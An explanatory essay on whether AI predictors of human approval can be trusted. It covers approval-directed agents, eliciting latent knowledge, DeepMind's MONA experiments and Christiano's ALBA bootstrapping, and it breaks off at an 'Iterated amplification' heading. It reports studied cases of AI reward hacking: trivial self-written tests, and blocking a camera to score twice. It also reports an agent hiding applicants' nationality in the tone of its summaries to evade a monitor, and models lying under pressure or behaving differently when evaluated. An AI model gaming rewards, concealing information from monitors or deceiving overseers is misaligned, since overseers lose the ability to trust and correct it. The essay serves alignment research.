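# Predicting human approval with an AI that is not yet trusted

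## The problem of relying on an AI's predictions before trusting the AI

Some plans for safe AI have a system do what a particular person would approve of, and rely on an AI to predict what that is. For example, suppose Hugh has inherited his mother's house, and the AI system that manages his affairs has found a buyer who will pay slightly less than the market price this week. Before accepting the offer, the system has to predict whether Hugh would approve of the sale if he understood the situation and had an afternoon to think about it.

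Hugh and the form of the question come from Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment. There, Hugh has a few hours to rate how good an action is from 0 to 1, and the system estimates the rating he would give. *Approval* here means the rating a person would give a proposed action if they considered it under stated conditions. The *overseer* is the person whose approval counts, alone or with AI helpers. The *predictor* is the AI system, or part of one, that estimates the rating.

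Hugh could check the estimate by spending the afternoon reaching his own conclusion, but then he would not have needed the predictor. To save the afternoon, he has to act on the estimate unchecked. A system is *trusted* when there is enough evidence to act on its output without checking each case. Trust of this kind is also a prediction about how the system will behave. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026), a machine-learning paper, bases trust in an AI model on the user's ability to forecast how the model will behave on future inputs. Hugh therefore needs a well-founded forecast of the predictor's behavior before he can rely on its estimate.

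### The circle

Written out in steps, the difficulty looks like this:

1. People want an AI system's conduct to stay within what an overseer approves of.
2. The overseer cannot rate every action. At an afternoon per plan Hugh gets through about 250 plans in a working year, and Arbital has in mind agents that may make billions of small decisions each second.
3. So an AI has to predict the ratings that the overseer never gives.
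4. The safety of the conduct now depends on those predictions, and therefore on the AI that makes them.
5. Nobody has yet established that this AI is safe to rely on. Keeping its conduct within human approval was supposed to take care of that.

In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Abram Demski asks "how do we trust the learned model of human evaluation itself" as a challenge to approval-directed agents, which take whichever action they predict the overseer would rate highest. These agents are attractive because they use human judgement to choose their actions, so a plan to manipulate the human should itself get a bad rating. But most of the time, that judgement comes from a learned model of the human.

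Such plans may still work. The reasoning is circular only if predicted approval is the sole reason to rely on the predictor, and evidence from another source can break the circle at step 5. But the predictor's own prediction that Hugh would approve of relying on it can't justify doing so, because a bad predictor could make that prediction as easily as a good one.

### Approval now, approval on reflection, and the person's good

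A predictor can be perfectly accurate about what a person would approve of, either immediately or after reflection, and still be a poor guide to what is good for them. If Hugh were asked on the spot whether to sell the house he grew up in, he would say yes, because he is tired of paying for an empty building. After an afternoon's thought he would say no, because his sister grew up there too and nobody has asked her. Neither of them knows that the council is about to put a waste depot across the road, which will reduce the house's value by a third by spring. Selling this week would be best for both of them.

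*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of the AI assistant Claude had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than the overall rate to conversations that could leave them with false beliefs, or in which they handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. The rate fell well below the overall one when the text showed signs that users had acted on the assistant's value judgements or sent a message it had drafted, but it stayed above the overall rate when users had adopted false beliefs.

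This is weaker evidence about how approval changes over time than it first looks. The comparison is between groups of conversations, and no user rated the same conversation twice. The signs that a user had acted often included expressions of regret, so a low rating is almost part of the category's definition. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, also cautions that people who leave feedback may not be typical users. The result on false beliefs is stronger evidence. People who had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories continued to approve of the conversations that helped convince them, so a predictor of their approval would have been right to forecast a thumbs up.

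More reflection would only partly fix this, because an afternoon's thought works on what Hugh already knows and would not turn up the waste depot. Arbital also warns that someone who reflected for very long might come to care less about the real world or become convinced of living in a simulation. The entry therefore favors a few hours at a desk under normal conditions, partly because short periods are easier to predict. Those predictions are also easier to check, since Hugh can spend an afternoon reflecting to see what he concludes, but nobody will spend ten years doing so.

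### How a prediction can be wrong

Suppose the predictor predicts that Hugh would approve after his afternoon, but he would not. It may simply lack information. If it has never been given anything Hugh wrote about his sister, it can only guess.

Or the AI may have learned a rule that is right in every training case but fails in new ones. In every earlier case on record, Hugh approved of whatever saved him trouble, so the record fits "Hugh likes what saves him trouble" and "Hugh likes what saves him trouble, so long as it is fair to his family" equally well. The house is the first case where these rules give different answers. *Distribution shift* is the general term for a difference between a predictor's training cases and the cases people later give it.

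The remaining possibility is that the system internally represents the correct answer, that Hugh would object, but outputs that he would approve. This could happen, for example, if its training rewarded outputs that let deals go through.

An ordinary accuracy test asks the system questions whose true answers are available and counts its errors. Hugh might spend an afternoon on each of fifty plans and compare his conclusions with the AI's predictions. This would expose plain ignorance fairly well, but with statistical limits. Even if all fifty predictions were correct, the error rate could still be nearly 6 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and that figure covers only plans of the sort he sampled.

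A test can expose a wrong rule only if it includes cases where the right rule would give a different answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with a thought experiment. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. It predicts what the vault's camera would show after each of many possible sequences of actions, then carries out a sequence whose footage people would judge to be good. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and some of those tamper with the camera. The designers therefore add a component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer.

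Two different reporters would score the same in that training. One translates the AI's internal model of the vault into human terms. The other predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. Their answers match on every easy case but differ once tampering becomes good enough to fool people. Christiano and colleagues do not claim to know which reporter training would produce, but they point out that any mistake in the human answers favours the second, because it reproduces the mistake.

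A predictor of approval has this problem too, even though its only job is to model Hugh's judgement. It should predict what Hugh would say if he understood the situation, but he based his recorded ratings on what he had seen. If the buyer's money does not exist and the summary Hugh sees hides this, a predictor that has learned to forecast his verdicts on summaries will report approval.

Adding more labelled examples does not always help either. Demski imagines teaching a system what counts as building a bridge. However many labels people add, the rule "whatever the humans labelled as bridge-building" will fit them at least as well as the intended rule does. Demski tentatively suggests having people judge the rules directly, for instance by classifying made-up cases set in worlds where nobody is labelling anything. This would require the system to explain what it has learned in terms people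 can understand, which is also an unsolved problem.

Another shift occurs once the system proposes the plans. Hugh's record contains only plans that relatives and colleagues chose to bring him, mostly because they expected him to like them. A predictor can learn from it that Hugh tends to approve of what people bring him, but this doesn't show whether he would approve of a plan nobody would have brought. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) makes the same point about negotiation, where people often concede because they already expect agreement, so records make concessions look more effective than they may be. In the paper's notation, recorded behaviour tests P(Y | h, a), the probability of a response Y given the history h and an action a that somebody took. Choosing an action requires P(Y | h, do(a)), where do(a) means that the system sets the action.

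Jiang and Wang audited 113 works from 1999 to 2026 to see how often researchers had tested such forecasts directly. They count a test as direct if the system or the experimenter selects an action, a real person responds, and the test scores a forecast that used the action to predict the response. Two works, one on tutoring and one on people's trust in robots, used a direct test as their main evaluation. Jiang and Wang checked every experiment in the 25 works on language models and found no direct tests. The audit covers a sample, and those two works turned up only in a late, targeted search, so there may well be others. It also concerns human responses in general, not just approval ratings. Even so, a good score on recorded ratings seems to be weak support for relying on a system that will choose its own proposals.

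Accuracy tests are least useful for detecting misreporting. A tester who sees a wrong answer cannot tell whether the system misreported or didn't know, and the test cannot detect misreporting that happens only outside it. Some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

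Researchers have built tests specifically for misreporting. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked 30 language models about checkable facts in two ways. They used neutral questions, repeated to check for consistency, to establish what a model believed. They then gave it a prompt with an incentive to state something false, such as writing publicity for a client. A statement that contradicted the model's belief counted as a lie, whether or not it was true. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Later systems have replaced those models, so the scores are out of date. The distinction between accuracy and honesty still matters, because a developer who measured only accuracy would have seen steady improvement and missed the decline in honesty.

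The method has two gaps when it comes to predicting approval. Ren and colleagues left out matters of opinion, so they did not test predictions of what a person would approve of. They also treat the answer a model gives when nothing pushes it to lie as its belief, so a system that gave the same false answer with and without that pressure would count as honest but mistaken, even if it was lying both times.

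### Information, veto, or target

The harm a wrong prediction does depends on how it is used. Hugh may treat it as information. If the system predicts that he will object for his sister's sake, he calls her and decides for himself. A wrong prediction may push him toward the wrong decision, but he can still catch the error. This protection weakens as the system gets more predictions right, because someone who has seen it be right a hundred times in a row will probably stop calling.

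A prediction used as a veto blocks plans that some other process proposes. Hugh's solicitor proposes the sale for ordinary reasons, and a predicted objection stops it. Hugh loses a good sale if that prediction is wrong. If the AI wrongly predicts approval, he is no worse off than he would be without the veto, as long as he hasn't dropped his other precautions because of it. The number of bad plans that get through depends on both the solicitor and the predictor.

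A system can also maximise the prediction itself, drawing up thousands of plans and carrying out the one with the highest predicted rating, without Hugh or his solicitor checking it first. This search makes errors more likely to matter, because it tends to find plans that the predictor overrates. The AI guarding the diamond works this way, which is how camera tampering can get the highest predicted rating. Better prediction on average does not guarantee better choices either. Jiang and Wang note that in the tutoring study by Mandel and colleagues, forecasts of learners' responses improved on data held back for testing, but the teaching policy selected with the help of those forecasts earned less reward.

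So a predictor can be reliable enough to consult even if it is too unreliable to use for picking the action with the highest predicted approval. A claim that it is reliable means little unless the claim specifies how the predictor will be used.

### Where confidence could come from

The evidence missing at step 5 has to come from outside the circle, and there are three proposed sources. One is the predictor's weakness. Designers set a capability limit by deliberately capping the predictor's model size, training or computation, so that it stays less capable than its overseer. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* starts with a weak agent that thinks for a long time to oversee a slightly smarter one, which then helps to oversee the next.

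In the same entry, the system also asks the real Hugh, with some probability, to judge each proposed action, and trains its model of his judgement on his answers.

The last is knowledge of how the predictor was built. If engineers know that it reproduces the process behind Hugh's judgements, for instance because they copied it from a detailed scan of his brain, they have reason to expect correct answers before seeing any.

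## Agents that act on predicted approval

The most direct way to apply predicted approval is to use it to choose an agent's actions. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed this in 2014. His Arbital entry has two characters, Hugh and Arthur, the agent that works for him. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If R(a) is the rating Hugh would give to action a, Arthur picks the a that maximises E[R(a)], where E is the probability-weighted average over everything Arthur is unsure about.

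Arthur would behave very differently under a similar-sounding rule, which is to pick whichever action would leave Hugh most satisfied afterwards. It could sell the house this week, tell Hugh's sister that Hugh had insisted, and pass on only the messages in which nobody complains. Hugh would be content by spring, and under this rule only his contentment matters, so deceiving him is as good as serving him well. Under Christiano's rule, Arthur has to estimate how Hugh would rate the whole plan, including the deception, if he considered it now. Hugh would rate it close to 0. Carrying out the plan would change what Hugh thinks in spring, but it would not raise the rating that Arthur is trying to maximise.

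This protection assumes that Hugh would understand the plan. If he would still misread it after an afternoon's thought, the plan can score well under either rule by exploiting his misreading. Christiano's rule only removes Arthur's reason to influence Hugh's later state of mind.

It also limits what Arthur can achieve. An approval-directed chess player makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. Christiano says the quality of Arthur's decisions is capped by the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's. He still thinks the arrangement is worthwhile, mostly because Hugh's rating is hypothetical. The real Hugh doesn't need to be present while many copies of Arthur work for him, and the hypothetical Hugh can think for longer than anyone would pay for, with assistants, powerful computers or the benefit of hindsight. The hypothetical Hugh can also rate much smaller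 decisions, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next. Enough sensible small decisions could add up to better chess than Hugh plays. Arthur might also help Hugh rate decisions.

To predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur has to decide which calculations to run, and a component that chooses them to make predictions accurate is pursuing a goal of its own. Christiano suggests applying the same rule inside Arthur, so that it runs a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. (At some depth this has to stop, and the program just executes its next instruction.) An agent built this way would have no approved reason to look for actions that Hugh overrates. Christiano says that whether such a design is feasible is probably the most important follow-up question. He worries about the alternative, which is to treat candidate agents as black boxes and select them by their behaviour,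 because an agent that earned the most approval in tests might not seek approval elsewhere. He thought it unlikely that people would build advanced AI that way, but the training of large neural networks is uncomfortably close to it.

### Three ways to define approval for a machine

Christiano sets aside how to build a sophisticated AI and imagines a black box that does the hard part. The way the programmers tell Arthur what approval means then depends on what input the box accepts.

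In the easiest case, the AI can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. For each available action, the programmers ask it in words what rating Hugh would give after a few hours of thought. To replace Hugh with a wiser overseer, they only have to edit the question.

At the opposite extreme, the box handles only perfectly precise statements, such as the claim that an algorithm returns a particular output for a given input. Approval then needs a mathematical definition, which requires some formal description of Hugh. Christiano has written such definitions. He is hesitant about them but finds it promising that the problem is tractable even under such harsh conditions.

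He is least comfortable with the case of learning from examples. Here Arthur maintains a probabilistic model of what its sensors will record and what ratings Hugh will enter. At each step T, it takes the action a with the highest expected value of approval_T(a), the rating Hugh would enter for that action at that step. Hugh can enter a rating for any action at any time, and Arthur updates its model when he does.

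A clever enough Arthur will work out that approval_T(a) refers to whatever rating Hugh later types in, which makes the later Hugh relevant again. Christiano argues that Arthur still won't try to manipulate him, because it only forecasts the ratings and does not choose actions to influence them. He concedes that the forecast depends on what Arthur expects itself to do. This looks like a gap in the argument, because if Arthur expects to deceive Hugh, it will forecast the ratings of a deceived Hugh, who may well rate the deception highly. Someone else might also gain access to the keyboard, and the expectation of fraudulent ratings could affect Arthur's choices before anyone typed them. Christiano would not want to use this version when the stakes are high.

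Anyone can now type Christiano's question into a language model in plain English and get a number back. This makes the easy case look close, but the answer may have all the problems of the hard case because the model learned to answer questions from examples.

### The bridge that might collapse

Arthur can predict Hugh's ratings perfectly and still do something reckless if Hugh rates actions in the wrong way. In Christiano's example, Arthur is considering whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. Suppose that Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0. Crossing then gets the 1 if the bridge will hold, and waiting gets it if the bridge will collapse.

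| How Hugh rates | Action | Bridge holds (99%) | Bridge collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action gets 1, the rest 0 | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Wait | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| By how much is at stake | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Wait | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Under the 0-or-1 scheme, Arthur crosses, because crossing is very probably the best action. The expectation of 0.99 for crossing is exactly right, but the scheme scores a needless delay the same as driving into a river. If Arthur followed the scheme at a hundred such bridges, the chance of at least one collapse would be about 63 per cent.

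In the lower half of the table, Hugh regards a delay as a thousandth as bad as a collapse. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but waiting now gets 0.999, so Arthur waits. If a safe crossing is rated 1 and a collapse 0, Arthur will wait whenever Hugh rates waiting above 0.99, which means he regards the delay as less than a hundredth as bad as the collapse.

Christiano also proposes that Hugh judge the decision by what Arthur knew when making it. Crossing gets a high rating only if Arthur knew that the bridge was safe, so crossing with a 1 per cent doubt gets a low one even when the bridge holds. He thinks Hugh should probably use both remedies. Either is easier if Hugh can tell what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it has considered, but that is hard for someone overseeing a complicated AI.

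Much of the feedback that companies collect has a similar defect. A thumbs up or thumbs down doesn't record how much was at stake, so a predictor could predict every rating correctly and still be a bad guide to risky decisions.

### How much damage a wrong prediction does

Christiano expects an approval-directed agent to "fail gracefully". If Hugh is apathetic and would rate everything superficially, Arthur does sloppy work, which someone notices and fixes. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to conceal the mistake from anyone who might correct it.

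Christiano extends the argument in another Arbital entry, which also covers systems that imitate people. He argues that even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to predict that they would not approve of being killed. He pictures the correct interpretation of what people want as the centre of a huge crater of interpretations that are good enough. An agent that lands anywhere in the crater will ask its user what to do and refrain from manipulating them, which brings it closer to the centre over time. On this view, the predictor needs to be roughly right at the start, which is much easier to establish than accuracy on every question.

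Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, objects that a predictor might be wrong in a more dangerous way. As Christiano reports the objection, the predictor could learn from its data that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, then apply this rule with a version of utility that differs slightly from the human one. Suppose Hugh consistently approves of actions that reduce pain, and the predictor learns to treat the absence of pain as most of what he values. It might then predict that he would approve of a plan that kills him painlessly. Hugh's ordinary ratings would give little warning of this error, because the rule fits them well.

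Christiano is "not impressed". He points out that this would be an objectively bad prediction, and that it looks comically bad to a human. His response therefore depends on how hard it is for the AI to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. He doubts that people find this easy only because they are people predicting other people. He still thinks it is pretty easy to predict that someone won't endorse an action that leaves them dead.

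For plans that openly involve killing someone, Christiano seems to have the stronger argument. A predictor that failed to predict disapproval of such a plan would probably get many simpler things wrong too, and testers would catch it. But most dangerous plans would not be described so clearly. When the description doesn't mention a death, having learned that people dislike dying helps the predictor only if it also infers that the plan would kill someone.

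Ryan Carey, commenting on the same entry, accepts the robustness argument for agents that sample their actions from roughly the range of things people do, but doubts it for agents that optimise. Suppose the predictor badly overrates one plan in a million. An agent that drew a plan at random from that range would almost never pick an overrated one. An agent that searched a billion plans for the highest predicted rating would come across about a thousand of them, and they would be the plans most likely to rank highest. Arthur's rule tells the agent to optimise, so Carey's objection applies to it directly. Having many good-enough interpretations of approval is much less reassuring when the agent's search favours the plans that its interpretation overrates.

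### Putting the overseer inside the agent

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* explains the appeal of Arthur's rule by comparing it with the solution to *wireheading*, an older problem in which an agent gets its reward by tampering with whatever supplies it. An agent that plans to maximise future reward has a motive to do this, because it can predict that it will receive the maximum reward if it rewrites its reward program to output the maximum.

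Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading, because designers can solve it by having the agent score its plans with its current reward program. That program gives no credit for a future in which the agent has rewritten it and accomplished nothing else. The hard problem arises when the score depends on how much a person likes the plan, since the agent can manipulate the person. Approval-directed agents apply the same approach to the person's judgment. The person as they are now judges a plan to manipulate them, just as the current program judges a plan to rewrite it.

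Acting on predicted approval raises the question of whether the learned model of the person can be trusted. Demski also asks how an agent that seeks approval for individual actions can compete with one that plans ahead, given the obvious advantages of planning.

In 2026, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, restated both problems more sharply. The overseer has no time to rate every plan and might not be able to read them, because they would be expressed in terms of the AI's own inscrutable model of the world. A learned substitute therefore has to rate the plans, and its ratings may differ from those the overseer would give.

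The other problem is that the substitute is only as knowledgeable as the overseer. An overseer outside the agent can wait to see whether an invention works, but a copy of their judgement inside the agent's thinking has to assess half-formed ideas. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and comes up with a line of research the overseer has never heard of, described in terms that mean nothing to them. Accurately predicting what the overseer would say about it is useless, because they have no idea what to say.

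Byrnes doesn't think Christiano's own algorithms for building such agents would work well, but he thinks people already do something similar when they act out of pride. Suppose Alex greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's praise, and he may be confident that he could get it by faking. But as soon as he thinks of faking, he imagines Hugh being appalled, so the plan feels bad and he usually drops it. Byrnes attributes this to an innate reward in the brain, which he calls Approval Reward, that gives people a small burst of pleasure when they see themselves as someone their heroes would approve of. Because Alex judges his plans by the imagined Hugh's reaction, the real Hugh is protected from manipulation.

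If Byrnes is right about the psychology, this arrangement is at least compatible with general intelligence. The analogy helps less with the problem of trust. Alex responds to what he believes Hugh values, and if he is wrong, nothing in the mechanism corrects him. Sometimes he will cheat anyway. Pride also seems to affect how people work more than what they conclude. A physicist may be scrupulously honest because of a hero who could not have understood her research, but she cannot work out which theory to pursue by imagining that hero's approval. Byrnes says he doesn't know how to solve either problem and has no plan for building such an AI.

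### MONA, an experimental version

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned a close relative of Christiano's rule into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and tested it. Christiano's Arthur consults a prediction of approval each time it acts, whereas MONA uses approval as a reward during training, which shapes how the agent behaves later.

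The method modifies reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Ordinarily, training adjusts each action to increase the sum of the reward it gets now and all the rewards that follow:

r(now) + r(next step) + … + r(last step)

An early action can therefore get credit for making a later reward easier to collect, even if it did so by interfering with how somebody measures that reward. The researchers call this multi-step reward hacking. MONA drops the later terms and puts the overseer's judgement in their place:

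r(now) + approval(now)

Here approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to make long-term plans, but only by taking steps whose value the overseer can see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under this objective an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current step, for instance by making a bad action look good to the overseer. The proof concerns incentives, so it does not guarantee that a trained agent will never carry out a multi-step hack.

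The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same feedback. In the first, a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same right answer, so that very simple code would pass. It earned high measured reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

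It isn't obvious why MONA should help here, since trivial tests are also correct tests. Filan (2025) raised this in a podcast interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers. Lindner replied that the model did not initially tend to write trivial tests, and that MONA gave it no incentive to start. He added that the grader probably had a slight preference for thorough tests despite its instructions, and that the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. So this preference, which the grader's instructions did not mention, probably contributed to the result. Lindner calls this somewhat intentional, since the grader was meant to stand in for human raters, who also tend to mark down things that look odd without knowing exactly what is wrong. But relying on such a preference means that MONA needs a predictor of approval that rates the first step of a hack at least slightly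 below honest work.

The second setting was a loan office. The agent rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70 per cent of the time. The ordinarily trained agent almost never set off the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without using nationality, because it had learned to hide that information in the tone of its summaries. Given two applicants who were identical except for nationality, each earning $61,468 and spending $61,113 a year, it described the Welsh one's finances favourably and warned that the English one had very little disposable income. Its performance collapsed when the researchers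 switched the nationalities, but the MONA agent's did not. The MONA agent scored roughly as well as possible without using nationality.

The team also accidentally ran a version that rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinarily trained agent still left it out and encoded it in the tone. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, in which case pressure to avoid the monitor did not cause the concealment.

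The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent has to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera with one box can score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the rates from the DeepMind team's released data for agents controlled by a neural network. The ordinarily trained agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of games and did what the designers intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA the figures were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent. The DeepMind team also used MONA to train an agent that already blocked the camera, and the agent stopped doing so.

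MONA's approval in this game was calculated from how good each position is for a player who never cheats. When the researchers added random errors to it, the agent often needed to look several steps ahead to do the task well, and looking further ahead made cheating more likely. They could still find a setting that worked with large errors. But a poor predictor of approval makes the right setting harder to choose, because designers will be tempted to compensate with the long-range optimisation that MONA was supposed to remove.

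### What the approval may depend on

The DeepMind team found that one seemingly sensible way of producing approval defeats the purpose. In the loan office, they had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from the agent's summary, and used the quality of that decision as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to encode nationality in the tone, because the frozen model detected it and made more accurate decisions. Short-sighted training did not prevent this, since the approval now depended on the consequences of the hack.

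Farquhar and colleagues therefore want approval to depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on how it turns out. This conflicts with Christiano's suggestion that the hypothetical Hugh could rate with the benefit of hindsight. If hindsight means seeing the results of a plan Hugh doesn't understand, it can bring back the incentive to produce results that only look good.

It also means that a more accurate predictor can be more dangerous. Suppose the loan office's overseer delegates to a prediction market, where traders bet on how well each summary will score. Some traders may spot the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score. The overseer, who hasn't spotted it, passes on their forecast as approval and so rewards the hack. The traders were right about the score, but the agent's safety depended on a forecast of what the overseer would think of the summary if they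 understood it.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a related objection to short-sighted training in 2020, which Filan put to Lindner. A person deciding whether to approve an action imagines its outcome, and they can be fooled about that too. Suppose an AI is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines a finished book that sells well, and approves, not realising that this book would be propaganda for AI. The agent then has an incentive to start long-term plans that look good in the overseer's imagination. MONA does not remove this incentive, but it limits the agent to deceiving the overseer within a single step, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be easier to detect than a scheme spread over many steps. They would combine MONA with other methods of detecting such deception.

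### What the restriction costs

The experiments also bear on Demski's question of whether such agents can compete. Ordinary reinforcement learning generally gets more of the reward that training measures, because it optimises the total directly. In the programming and loan settings, the extra reward came from cheating, so the designers lost nothing they wanted by giving it up. In other tasks, the extra reward would reflect something the designers do want. When the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised only afterwards that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA, because no overseer would have approved of it beforehand.

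A MONA agent can still, in principle, outperform one that only imitates an expert. The MONA paper proves that if approval equals the expected future reward of letting an expert finish the task, a perfectly optimised MONA agent will do at least as well as the expert, and that with ideal approval it will do as well as any agent could. These results concern measured reward, and they assume perfect optimisation and someone who can supply the approval. In January 2025 the team did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose failures they thought developers could still detect and patch. They intended it for later systems whose strategies people would be unable to evaluate.

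### Learning the approval as well

Camera Dropbox gave MONA an exact approval signal, which no real overseer could provide. Heath replaced it with a learned one. He trained two simple classifiers on recorded play, one to predict whether a move was part of the intended behaviour and the other whether it was part of cheating, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval signal. The best of the resulting agents never cheated in testing, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, against 99.9 per cent with exact approval.

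The absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. An agent that fails at nearly everything would rarely manage to block the camera and score twice. Heath makes this point and adds that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent any coherent strategy, good or bad. His training runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and he ran most configurations only once. In full-length runs, the agent might learn to do the task or to block the camera.

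## Training a weak predictor first and raising its capability in steps

Heath's classifiers may have been too weak to teach an agent any strategy. That is a defect in an experiment, but it could be an advantage at the start of a real project, because people can safely study a predictor of approval that is too limited to work out a deception. They can then train a slightly more capable predictor and check it with help from the one they have already checked.

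Suppose Hugh's first predictor handles only small household matters, such as whether he would approve of changing his electricity supplier. He can understand such a plan fully in a few minutes, so his ratings are well informed and he can check any prediction he doubts. A predictor too weak to follow a contract will struggle to mislead him about it. If its prediction about the supplier is wrong, he loses only a few pounds.

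The damage a predictor can do depends on what it controls as well as on how capable it is. A very simple predictor that authorises payments from Hugh's account could still empty it. A vague understanding of people won't stop a system from paying a fraudulent invoice, though it is enough, according to Arbital's *Act based agents*, to rule out killing the user.

A predictor's weakness also limits what we can learn from testing it. Like Christiano and colleagues' two reporters, a predictor of Hugh's informed judgement and a predictor of his reaction to a summary give the same answers in easy cases. We therefore can't tell from fifty correct predictions about household matters which rule the predictor learned. The difference will appear only when plans are complicated enough for a summary to leave out something important. Capping the predictor's capability makes it safer to test, but a competent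 person or system still has to test each stronger version at its own level.

### Hugh with Arthur's help

Christiano's early answer was to let Hugh use Arthur as an adviser. The Arbital entry on bootstrapping needs surprisingly little machinery for this. With the sale of the house as the example, it works as follows:

1. Arthur considers selling the house. The rating of the sale is whatever Hugh would say if Arthur, instead of selling, asked him to rate it.
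2. While making up his mind, Hugh may consult Arthur. He might ask what similar houses have sold for, or how his sister is likely to feel.
3. Giving an answer is also an action, so Arthur chooses its answers by Hugh's approval too, and Hugh may ask Arthur for help in rating those.
4. With some probability, the system puts a proposal to the real Hugh and trains its model of his judgement on what he says.
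5. As Arthur improves, Hugh gets better advice, and Arthur learns from better ratings.

Steps 2 and 3 define an infinite regress from the start. In practice, an untrained Arthur is not much use as an adviser, so Hugh rates proposals mostly alone at first. Arthur's help becomes useful as data accumulates. In principle, the process continues until the available technology, rather than Hugh's ability, limits Arthur's intelligence. The Arbital entry on approval-directed agents mentions other ways for Arthur to help, such as advising Hugh on how to define a better overseer or directly overseeing a more powerful successor.

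Under this arrangement, Arthur's target changes over time. In January, Hugh approves of the sale after thinking about it alone. By June his adviser is good enough to find the council's plans for the waste depot, and he approves more strongly. A predictor trained on the whole record has to determine whether it is predicting Hugh's judgment in January or his better-informed judgment in June. Although the older ratings accurately record what Hugh thought at the time, they are poor examples of what he would say now.

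A bigger worry is that nothing in these steps limits Arthur's ability. The argument for bootstrapping relies on each agent being only slightly smarter than its overseer, but here Arthur's ability depends on how quickly it learns. With a powerful learning algorithm, Arthur might overtake Hugh after a few hundred ratings. From then on, Hugh would be rating Arthur's proposals based on advice from Arthur itself, a system that nobody has grounds to trust.

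### ALBA

Christiano's ALBA proposal, from 2016, adds a control for this. It assumes that engineers have a learning algorithm whose capability they can throttle with a parameter, c, which might stand for the size of the network or the amount of computation it gets. It also assumes a protocol for turning a trusted agent into a slower but stronger overseer, for instance by splitting each question among many copies of the agent. Write Train(O, c) for the agent that results from training with overseer O at capability c, and Amplify(A) for the stronger overseer built from agent A. The procedure is then:

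1. Set c₁ low enough that Hugh is clearly more capable than the learner, and train the first agent on his ratings: A₁ = Train(Hugh, c₁).
2. Build a stronger overseer from that agent: O₁ = Amplify(A₁).
3. Raise the parameter to c₂, still low enough that O₁ is more capable than the learner, and train the next agent: A₂ = Train(O₁, c₂).
4. Build O₂ from A₂, raise c again, and repeat until c is as high as the technology allows.

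Amplifying repeatedly without training would soon take far too much compute. Suppose an overseer consults its agent 100 times for each rating. O₁ then takes 100 times as much compute to run as A₁. An overseer that consulted O₁ 100 times would take 10,000 times as much, and one more layer would bring that to a million. Training avoids this by compressing O₁'s slow judgement into A₂, which answers in a single step. The next overseer then needs only 100 consultations with a fast agent for each rating, and it doesn't have to rate every decision. If it rates one in a thousand, and each consultation takes about as much compute as a decision, oversight adds about a tenth to the compute needed to run the agent.

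The cap in ALBA is temporary, because Christiano wanted the last agent to be as capable as any other AI of its time. In slides for a talk, Christiano (2017) says the goal is to produce aligned versions of "whatever AI systems actually work", where an aligned system is roughly one that tries to do what its users want. He links to code for ALBA, which he describes as a way to bootstrap reward functions for reinforcement learning. The learning algorithm comes from outside ALBA, and the key challenge is to produce a reward function that is safe to train it on.

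### Iterated amplification

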